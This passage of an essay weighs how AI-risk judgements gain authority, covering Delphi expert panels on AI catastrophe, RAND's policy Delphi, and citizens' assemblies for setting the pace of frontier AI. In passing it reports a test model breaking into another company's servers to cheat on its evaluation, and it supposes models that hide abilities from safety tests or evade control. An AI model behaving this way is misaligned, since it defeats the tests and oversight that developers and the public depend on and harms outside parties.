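Sackman, who also worked at RAND, drew on about 150 Delphi studies in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and compared the method with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies set for questionnaires and experiments. He called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique in principle and probably in practice".

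He complained that organisers chose experts by no rule that another team could repeat, wrote vague questions, and accepted snap answers to complicated ones, all of which better organisers could fix. His other objections were more fundamental. He reported that in many cases experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers, which undermines the reason for assembling experts at all. He thought that what organisers called consensus was often "manipulated group suggestion", a harsher description of the pull of the median that Dalkey had measured. He also objected that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, helped by the prestige of the word "expert". Above all, he doubted the accuracy of Delphi forecasts unless organisers tied the questions to outcomes that outsiders could verify.

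Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound, except perhaps to explore a problem informally. He admitted that he had suggested rather than proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and that he had not compared the method with rivals such as simulation or scenarios. The missing comparison is a gap in his argument, because officials who give up Delphi still need some way to use opinion. He recommended rigorous questionnaires and controlled experiments instead, which would produce clearer answers about AI catastrophe but, like Delphi, could not verify them.

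### The panel of 272 experts

The study by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT and the University of Queensland released in June 2026, is a good test of how far the method has improved. It meets some of Sackman's demands. The team defined an expert as someone with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. They tried out the questionnaire on six people who explained their reasoning as they answered, and they published the data.

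The researchers recruited panellists through direct invitations, referrals from other panellists, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track only the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited people (20 per cent) completed the survey. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Nine worked at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the analysis or reporting.

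The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 panellists (79 per cent) finished all three. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

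Between rounds, the team showed panellists histograms of the group's answers, each other's anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. It also pre-filled each person's previous answers. This saved time but made keeping an answer the easiest option, so an unchanged estimate does not necessarily mean that the panellist reconsidered it and still believed it.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

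| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

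Average severity reflects all five levels, so these are not simply the five risks most likely to cause catastrophe. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals, at about 17 per cent, well above its figure for false information.

Panellists' estimates for every risk were lower under pragmatic mitigations, but none fell below 5 per cent. Besides the three risks in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) stayed above 10 per cent. The team kept its description of the mitigations short to avoid steering panellists, and concedes that they may have imagined quite different policies. It also could not tell whether the estimates fell most for the risks that are easiest to reduce or just for those that started highest.

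### What the 10 per cent figure measures

The panel's estimates are means, and a mean can exceed 10 per cent even when most of the experts gave far lower estimates. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and a tenth expert puts it at 90 per cent, the mean is 10.8 per cent. Something like this may have happened, since Saeri and colleagues report that the panellists disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. The intervals in the table indicate only how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, and they leave out any error that such experts share.

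The team also did not apply a consensus test to these estimates. For their ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, they counted a result as consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent (50 per cent in the supplement) fell exactly on it. They argue that such a cut-off does not suit probabilities spread over five levels, and that making each expert choose a single level would have hidden the expert's uncertainty. This is a good reason for the design, but it means that the study's best-known result is an average of experts who disagreed, so its authority cannot come from agreement among them.

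The word "catastrophic" covered ten areas of harm, so besides a million deaths or a $100 billion loss it could mean a global loss of privacy or irreversible authoritarian rule. The paper acknowledges that these may not be equally bad and that panellists may have had different ones in mind. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the total would reach the $100 billion threshold, even in a future where people were flourishing. Another thought that cyberattacks involving AI were already costing more than $20 billion a year, which would exceed $100 billion over five years.

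The team had anticipated part of this problem. In the pilot, "catastrophic" losses began at $10 billion, and the team raised that threshold because existing damage already exceeded it. The new scale had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and at least one panellist asked where to put them.

It was also unclear what panellists should compare the harm with. One asked whether the team wanted the total harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Commenting on a post by one of the authors, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo similarly asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk, and whether AI was simply becoming associated with risks that existed anyway. For example, criminals who now use AI would have stolen some of the same money without it. If panellists counted everything these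 criminals stole, their estimates would be high even if AI had added little danger, and the study would do badly on the sensitivity test.

These distinctions can easily be lost in news coverage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The article explained further down that the definition also included financial losses, but a reader who stopped at the opening would have taken the figure for a forecast of deaths.

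The choice of raters may have pushed the estimates up, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. People who devote their careers to a danger usually think it serious, and those who nominate themselves for a survey about it may be more worried still. Their approach has some support, since Dalkey found that groups whose members rated themselves as more competent on a question tended to answer it more accurately. But different people rated each risk, so differences between the estimates for two risks may partly reflect who rated them.

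One part of the survey avoids this problem, because all the panellists saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8 per cent chose them, and concentration of power came second. This fits the specialists' ratings fairly well, but overreliance on AI came eighth on this list and twentieth by severity.

Comparing the study's results with forecasters' estimates is less informative than it looks. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Ten per cent is about 29 times the higher figure and 1,000 times the lower one. However, the tournaments counted only events that kill around 800 million people as catastrophes, and nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if both groups had answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues also say their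 results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a loose standard, because it would treat 2 per cent and 20 per cent as agreeing even though only the second is above the study's 10 per cent threshold.

### From "over 10 per cent" to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues draw a policy conclusion from the estimates, writing that under many risk-governance frameworks a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes the risks in a section heading as "far above standard tolerability thresholds", and in it Neil Thompson, a co-author, makes the comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

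The two frameworks the paper cites here are American dam safety guidelines from the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Nobody would accept a dam with that chance of killing a million people, so the comparison is sound for the deadliest outcomes. It is much weaker for a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. Engineers can also inspect a dam and study the failures of others, whereas the panel's 10 per cent summarises beliefs, and the authors decline to treat it as a calibrated frequency.

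They have a better argument, which is that the case for safeguards does not depend on the exact number. Even if the panel overestimated the risk from weapons and cyberattacks tenfold, the chance would still be about 2 per cent, and if even a modest share of that involved mass deaths, it would justify a good deal of expense. But this argument rests mostly on the size of the harm. The experts need only show that the chance is not negligible, so the study's precise figures and intervals add little.

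Adding the 18 risks together would be a worse mistake, and both the paper and MIT Sloan warn against it. If each risk had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were all independent, but only 10 per cent if they were 18 descriptions of the same event. The categories overlap, so the risks are not all independent, and the panel never estimated the combined risk.

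The study's website also credits the panel with conclusions it did not reach as a group. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules, and international coordination with structural reform. Yet the paper lists as a limitation that the survey did not ask which safeguards would work or should be adopted. The panel did rate governments and developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible for most risks, and some members called for regulation in their comments. Many members are also co-authors of the paper and may well support its recommendations. But the recommendations did not go through the anonymous rounds that are supposed to give a Delphi result its authority.

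### A second panel with a different message

RAND, where the Delphi method began, has used it to ask experts directly about policy. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two it rated most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

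A minister who read both studies would get conflicting advice. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and call for regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, while Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that do not need the federal government. The panels' findings were compatible, because a government can be responsible for a danger and still be unlikely to deal with it. Elie Alhajjar, one of the three RAND authors, is also listed as an author of the MIT-led paper. The advice differs largely because the organisers chose to ask different questions.

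RAND's panellists became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures over successive rounds. They may have learned from each other about real obstacles, or some may have simply followed the pessimists. In a panel of 24, a few people with firm views could also have had a large effect.

Some of this panel's judgements can already be compared with events, unlike an estimate of catastrophe. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years, and as of early December 2026 it had not done so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, covers three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law. However, less than two years of the period had passed, and the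 three bills suggest that such measures are more likely than the panel thought.

The executive branch moved faster. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

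None of this amounts to comprehensive regulation, so it does not refute the panel's forecast. It counts against the low rating for government restrictions on particular actors, at least on feasibility, because officials imposed one with powers they already had. It is not evidence about whether such restrictions are desirable or make a catastrophe less likely.

Romanosky and colleagues also expected that progress might depend on the states, where the record is mixed. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. But the bills cover topics ranging from deepfakes and biased decision-making to rogue AI systems, so these totals are poor evidence of progress in preventing catastrophe.

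## The view that authority comes from including the people affected

If Estlund is correct, the experts on a Delphi panel have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear, however well they can estimate it. Some political theorists hold that a decision about AI gains authority when the people it affects take part in making it. Many of them favour citizens' assemblies, whose members have time to learn about a subject before judging it.

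In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and thinks the vast majority of people would refuse the trade if they had a say. The polls Austin cites only partly support this. In them, 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, but someone can want either and still accept some harm in exchange for the benefits.

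Polls are a crude way to include people. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, thinks that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge a particular proposal. People who answer a poll also have little chance to learn about the drawbacks of a slowdown, whereas an assembly should show what they would think once they knew them.

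### The steps of an assembly

Organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar bodies, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). Most follow the same steps, and an organiser can influence the result at each one.

The body that commissions an assembly sets its question before inviting anyone. An assembly asked how the government should speed up the safe use of AI cannot easily recommend slowing down. The commissioning body can also limit the options. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would select three constitutions for AI systems from a pool supplied partly by the leading AI companies. Members would not draft any themselves, so they could do little if they disliked the whole pool.

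The organisers then send invitations to thousands of people or households picked at random. Most recipients do not reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. If 30 per cent of the public is very worried about AI and these people are twice as likely to accept as everyone else, they will make up about 46 per cent of the volunteers.

A second lottery picks the members, often around 100, from among the volunteers. The organisers stratify it by setting quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the aim as giving everyone a roughly equal chance of selection, though people who never volunteer have no chance. The organisers choose which characteristics to balance, and if they leave out attitudes to AI, most of the surplus of worried people in the example may remain. The organisers also affect who can attend through how much they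 pay members and whether they provide childcare and interpreters.

In the next stage, the briefing, members read an information pack and hear introductory talks. In the Tech Policy Press proposal, this stage lasts three months, and AI experts in government and industry compile the materials. Some of the people with most at stake in the decision would therefore be teaching the people who make it. They could influence members without saying anything false, for example by spending a week on the benefits for medicine and an afternoon on the risk of losing control of AI.

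Witnesses then give evidence and answer questions. Organisers often try to be fair by inviting equal numbers from each side, but this can mislead members if experts are split nine to one. Members can partly correct this if the rules let them call their own witnesses, though they have to know whom to ask for.

Most of the discussion happens in small groups, each with a facilitator who draws out quiet members and restrains talkative ones. The facilitator also decides when to move on and which remarks to write down. Some organisers now use AI for parts of this work. Chwalisz and colleagues welcome tools such as live translation but warn against AI moderators that enforce rigid speaking times and systems that weigh competing perspectives for the members.

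The groups then draft recommendations, which somebody has to merge. If one group wants to permit a technology only with independent inspection and another wants to permit it outright, careless merging may drop the inspection requirement. Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that presenting members with an AI-written summary as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

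Finally, the members vote, usually by secret ballot, and the organisers send the results to the commissioning body. The voting rule can change the outcome, since a proposal with 60 of 100 votes passes by simple majority but fails if the rules require two-thirds.

Organisers of both Delphi panels and citizens' assemblies choose the questions and the participants, but Delphi panellists already know the subject and can object to a slanted summary. Assembly members learn much of what they know about it from the organisers, so they are less likely to notice what the briefing left out, unless people with opposing interests have checked it beforehand.

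### Why a diverse group might judge well

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes replacing elected legislators with randomly selected citizens in her book *Politics Without Politicians*, which Nwanevu (2026) reviews in *Can We Save Democracy?*. She argues that elections favour wealthy, confident people who are rather alike, while a lottery brings together people who think differently. For example, a mathematician, a poet and a linguist might crack a code that would defeat three top mathematicians. A randomly chosen assembly is also small enough for its members to discuss a problem properly, which millions of voters cannot do.

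Her earlier book, *Democratic Reason* (2012), supports this argument with two mathematical results. One is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to about 25 and 2 per cent. Adding members therefore makes the majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less often than that.

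It is hard to know which applies to a technical question about AI. An assembly might be asked, for example, whether a safety test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. Everyday experience helps little here, and natural assumptions may be wrong, such as the assumption that a model that behaves well in testing will behave well in use. Members' competence therefore depends largely on what the witnesses teach them.

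That also undermines their independence. Suppose the briefing has a two-thirds chance of being sound, which gives each member a 70 per cent chance of being right, and a one-third chance of being misleading, which lowers that to 40 per cent. On average a member is still right 60 per cent of the time. But a majority of 101 is now right only about 67 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right after a sound briefing and almost always wrong after a misleading one. Enlarging the assembly does not help, and a majority of 11 would do slightly better, at 70 per cent, because a small group sometimes votes against a misleading briefing by luck.

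More sources of information would help. If three assemblies of 101 people each had a separately prepared briefing, with the same chance of being sound, at least two of the assemblies would reach the right verdict about 75 per cent of the time. Together, those 303 people would be about as reliable as the 11 independent voters. An organiser who wants accurate answers should therefore pay for a second set of witnesses before a second hundred members.

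The other result Landemore uses is a theorem about group problem-solving that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. As a simple example, suppose there are four possible plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 points. Maya can turn either of the two worst plans into the best one, but can't improve the plan worth 3. Tom can turn only the 3-point plan into the best one. If each starts from a plan picked at random, Maya averages 8.25 points and Tom 5.75. Two people who think exactly like Maya still average 8.25, because both get stuck on the 3-point plan, whereas Maya and Tom together always reach 10.

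Hong and Page proved a general version, in which a randomly chosen team outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals if the pool of people is large enough. They assume that everyone agrees on how good each plan is, that nobody ever swaps a plan for a worse one, and that for every plan except the best, somebody in the population can improve it. They also assume that no one can always find the best plan alone, and that one type of person does better alone than any other type.

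The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions of the Hong-Page theorem contain nearly the whole conclusion. The theorem's "best individuals" are all copies of one person, while the random team is large enough to include someone who can get past each obstacle. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's political use of the result. In 2019 Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues reported simulations in which the advantage of diverse groups depended on how random the problem was. When the problem had more structure, so that skill on one part carried over to another, the best performers could do better.

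Despite this criticism, the theorem can still describe when diversity helps, but its conditions do not fit an assembly on AI very well. Tom is useful to Maya because both can see that his plan is better. A layperson may be unable to tell which of two safety proposals is better, and a persuasive member may talk the group into the worse one. The conditions are easier to meet when members bring knowledge that engineers lack. A nurse may see at once why a plan to use AI in hospital triage would fail on a night shift, and the engineers could recognise that she is right.

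Both theorems also assume that there is a correct answer. Landemore accepts this, and has written that an "independent standard of correctness" makes normative thinking about politics possible. Nwanevu replies that deciding whether a defendant committed murder is a different kind of task from deciding whether a country should have the death penalty. If he is right, the theorems do not apply to the questions of value for which assemblies seem best suited, and an assembly's authority on those questions would have to come from including people fairly. The theorems still apply to technical questions, but members' competence and independence are most doubtful there.

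### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has worked for several years with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. With Andrew Sorota, they argued for using random selection to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Their newer proposal responds to a change of mood in the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's systems, and Altman made the same promise within hours.

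Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, thinks such promises cannot hold by themselves, because any company that stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Manufacturers stopped using ozone-damaging refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, set a date to end their use.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. The companies resist binding rules, arguing that China would win if they slowed down, while each government fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but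 certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose the United States and China each value a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, its expected value from slowing down is 4*q*, so it should slow down only if *q* is above 75 per cent. Raising its confidence from 60 to 80 per cent would change its choice without anyone forcing it.

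Landemore and Tang think that such confidence requires both verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could verify whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies would hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a competitor would have little reason to trust their reports, and a foreign government even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the leading companies and national governments, so that officials in Beijing and Washington would not have to trust each other's appointees.

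This argument works only if the race is a stag hunt. If a lead over a rival that held back were worth 5, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would do better to race however much it trusted the other. President Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown, told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. Reassurance about China would not be enough to persuade a leader who believes this to slow down. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the country ahead, but forecasters and expert panels disagree about that risk.

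The assembly's role as a witness is also unclear. A hundred citizens cannot tell whether a data centre is secretly training a forbidden model, and a rival government would not accept their word that it isn't. They could more plausibly decide what counts as a safe pace, or choose and supervise the inspectors. Even then, the assembly would need access to the countries it was meant to reassure. A government could destroy the independence that makes the assembly useful by refusing to let organisers recruit its citizens or by putting pressure on participants.

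The choice of convener raises the same difficulty. Landemore suggests the United Nations in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The UN had set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments a year earlier, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* It has a better claim to speak for the world than any company does, but it answers to its member governments, and the assembly is supposed to be independent of them. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI also wants global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. A global assembly is at least feasible. In 2026, one on food and climate brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories for seven weeks of video calls, according to Democracy Without Borders.

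Because a global assembly would take years to organise properly, Landemore's August plan begins with faster methods. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and, within months, draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. People would then debate the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result. The final statement would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. That would be too slow to do much to control an AI race that may be over in a few years, though the statement could give governments something to agree on sooner.

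Landemore admits that the early drafts would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity and AI models tend to understate the diversity of people's values. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the documents. This is a good reason to keep improving an imperfect text, but it does not show that the people left out had reason to accept the first version.

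### Whether everyone else has to defer

Lafont's complaint that some theories of democracy require citizens simply to defer applies especially to assemblies. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she points out that members may resemble the public when they arrive, but the process is meant to change their views, so by the end they hold views that the public may not share. A citizen who disagrees with their recommendation cannot tell whether taking part would have changed her mind too, and she cannot hold the members to account. If the recommendation is binding, she has to defer to it blindly. She also defers to elected politicians, but she can vote against them at the next election.

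Nwanevu makes a related objection to Landemore's claim that a lottery distributes power equally. The United States has about 270 million adults, so each would have about a 1 in 540,000 chance of a seat in a national assembly of 500. "A losing lottery ticket, of course, is just a piece of paper," he writes. He also doubts that a member can stand in well for someone because they share the same age, race and class, and he asks which of two assemblies would represent the public if they reached opposite conclusions.

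This could happen quite often. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would support a slowdown after a full briefing. Even if organisers could draw 101 people from the whole population at random, there would be a 16 per cent chance that most of them opposed it, and two such assemblies would disagree about a quarter of the time. A vote of 80 to 21 would be much better evidence of what an informed public would think.

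Defenders of assemblies reply that if an assembly publishes its reasons and the evidence it heard, citizens can judge the recommendation for themselves instead of deferring blindly. Few will read a long report, though. The government can also put the recommendation to a referendum, as Landemore often suggests. This returns the decision to everyone, but most voters will lack the briefing that was the reason for holding an assembly. Lafont herself would keep assemblies for purposes that do not require deference, such as challenging a policy or starting a public debate.

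The most persuasive reply is that people already have to live with the decisions of a few AI companies, whose managers they did not choose and cannot remove. An assembly with some influence over those companies would give outsiders more control than they have today, even if most of them were never invited. This argument is much weaker when an assembly would take power from an elected parliament. A global assembly falls somewhere in between, because it would not displace an elected world parliament, but there is also no world referendum to check it.

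### Whether laypeople know enough

A blunter objection is that much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, so there is little reason to expect it to judge AI well. The usual reply is that assembly members spend days or weeks on the subject, often for pay, and can question specialists, unlike someone reading the news. An assembly therefore does more than collect the opinions people arrive with. How much this improves their judgement has to be measured, but people who have heard the evidence should at least make fewer basic mistakes.

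This reply makes Lafont's objection harder to answer. The more the members learn, the less they resemble the public they are supposed to represent, but if they learn very little, they will share the public's errors. An assembly's defenders therefore have to claim that members' knowledge changes while their values stay representative. That is plausible if someone who dislikes gambling with other people's lives leaves with the same attitude and a better idea of the odds. It is less plausible if she also learned from the briefing to think of AI mainly as a race against China.

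### What an assembly should decide

One way to meet the objection about knowledge is to give assemblies only the questions that suit them. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a blog post from August, recommends that assemblies say what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted within those norms. It advises against having them diagnose technical incidents, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. It also advises against having them choose the response to an emergency while it is happening, though they could set limits on what officials may do well in advance.

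A recent incident shows how the division might work. According to Tang, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's servers to find the answers to its test, and OpenAI admitted in its report that cheating had happened before but that this case came to light only because it harmed an outside firm. Engineers are the right people to find out how the model got out. But an assembly could have settled, before the test began, whether a developer must tell the public about cheating that harms nobody outside the company, because that question is about what companies owe other people.

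But diagnosis also involves a value judgement. Suppose engineers think there is a 15 per cent chance that a model is deliberately evading control. Whether they should declare an emergency depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. If it would be nine times as bad, they should declare an emergency whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, so 15 per cent is enough. If it would be only four times as bad, they should wait until the chance is above 20 per cent. Engineers who make this decision alone are using a ratio like this, even if they never state it.

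An assembly could set the ratio in advance and leave the probability to the engineers. This would preserve much of the proposed division of labour, but members cannot sensibly choose a ratio without some idea of what a false alarm involves. Shutting down a chatbot for an hour does much less harm than shutting down a system that hospitals rely on. Someone has to explain this to them, and that person can influence the ratio.

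Acceptable risk is even harder to separate from the facts. Suppose an assembly rules that a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years is too high. The forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030 are below that limit, and those of the panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues are above it. Because the two groups defined catastrophe so differently, an official applying the limit would have to choose a definition as well as an estimate. That choice would determine whether development could continue, so the official would be making the decision even though the assembly had set the standard.

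An assembly can keep more control by specifying what the limit covers, who should estimate the risk and what should happen when estimates conflict. For example, it might require a developer to pause if either of two independent teams puts the chance of a million deaths above the limit. Members can choose that rule without understanding how a model works, because they are deciding who should bear the burden when experts disagree. The experts have no special authority to decide that for them.

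An assembly that reviews an institution's conduct afterwards avoids time pressure, but it still needs to know what happened. If the company under review supplies the only account, members may apply sound norms to misleading facts. They would need investigators who have access to the company's records but do not report to it, and the right to send those investigators back with further questions.

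## The view that shared scenarios prepare people rather than predict

An assembly that decides in advance when a developer must pause has to imagine the situations in which its rule will apply. Supporters of participatory foresight think imagining them is useful in itself. People who work through a possible future together may discover what they had taken for granted or notice a harm that nobody was watching for, and they can practise responding while mistakes still have minor consequences.

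A fire drill is useful if staff discover a locked back door, even if the building never burns. A scenario about a rogue AI system could likewise succeed even if no such system ever appears. Rich Girven, who works on crisis exercises at RAND, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction.

Probability still matters, because preparation takes time and money. Suppose that preparing for some crisis costs $1 million and would save $40 million if the crisis came. If the chance of the crisis is 5 per cent, the preparation would save $2 million on average, but at 1 per cent it would save only $400,000. So the organisers of an exercise must believe that the scenario, or something like it, is likely enough to justify the effort. They need less confidence in any one scenario if the same preparation would help in many of them, as backup communications probably would.

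A scenario exercise meant to prepare people can succeed whether or not the scenario comes true, so it has to be judged by its effect on participants. One sign of failure would be that participants leave with the assumptions they brought, or identify only gaps that the organisers already knew about. A worse failure would be to prepare people for the wrong crisis, so that officials who have practised for an AI cyberattack mistake an ordinary software fault for one. The best test would be to assign officials at random to a two-hour exercise or to two hours with a written briefing, and then give both groups a simulated crisis that neither has seen. If the exercise group did no better, the claim that the exercise prepares people would be doubtful, even if participants had enjoyed it.

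### A policy Delphi on European AI

The organisers of a policy Delphi look for disagreements among experts instead of a shared estimate. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on the future of AI governance in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025).

The researchers tested their questions at a round table in Brussels, and in April 2024 invited 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry to take part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire. They rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for probability and once for desirability, ranked some priorities and explained their answers. The researchers used these replies to write a second questionnaire about specific policies, which 19 people answered. Twelve of them had also answered the first, so 29 experts took part in all.

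The researchers did not show the panel the full first-round results or ask anyone to revise an answer, and they let new people join halfway. They wanted a wide range of views, but the experts had little chance to respond to each other's reasoning, and the result was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi.

These are the average ratings from the first round:

| Statement about the future | Desirability | Probability |
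|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to EU strategy | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety | 3.33 | 2.68 |
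| EU regulation drives companies and workers abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap". The clearest result is that the experts rated the least desirable future as the most likely. The paper's conclusion that the experts saw citizen participation and international governance as the most improbable options is slightly overstated. Both averages are just below the neutral midpoint of 3, and two other statements scored lower, one of which described an outcome the experts did not want.

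The experts' support for participation also had limits. On average, they ranked citizen participation last among five priorities for AI governance, although the average ranks were close and several experts found the ranking difficult. One commented that defining the mechanisms participation could feed into mattered even more.

The study did better at exposing an assumption of EU lawmakers, who try to keep technology laws up to date through neutral wording and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision. Of six ways to make the AI rules durable, the panel ranked resources for enforcement first and sandboxes last. However, only three of the 29 experts came from industry, and a panel with more company staff might have ranked sandboxes higher.

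Ojanen and colleagues also point out that later events matched several of the panel's expectations, including the absence of safety restrictions on large models. This suggests that foresight's supporters do consider accuracy when the results are favourable.

### Scenarios for weighing policies

People who live with a technology may know about harms that experts miss, but they may also propose remedies that are illegal or impossible. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to combine what these people know with what experts know. They looked at three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

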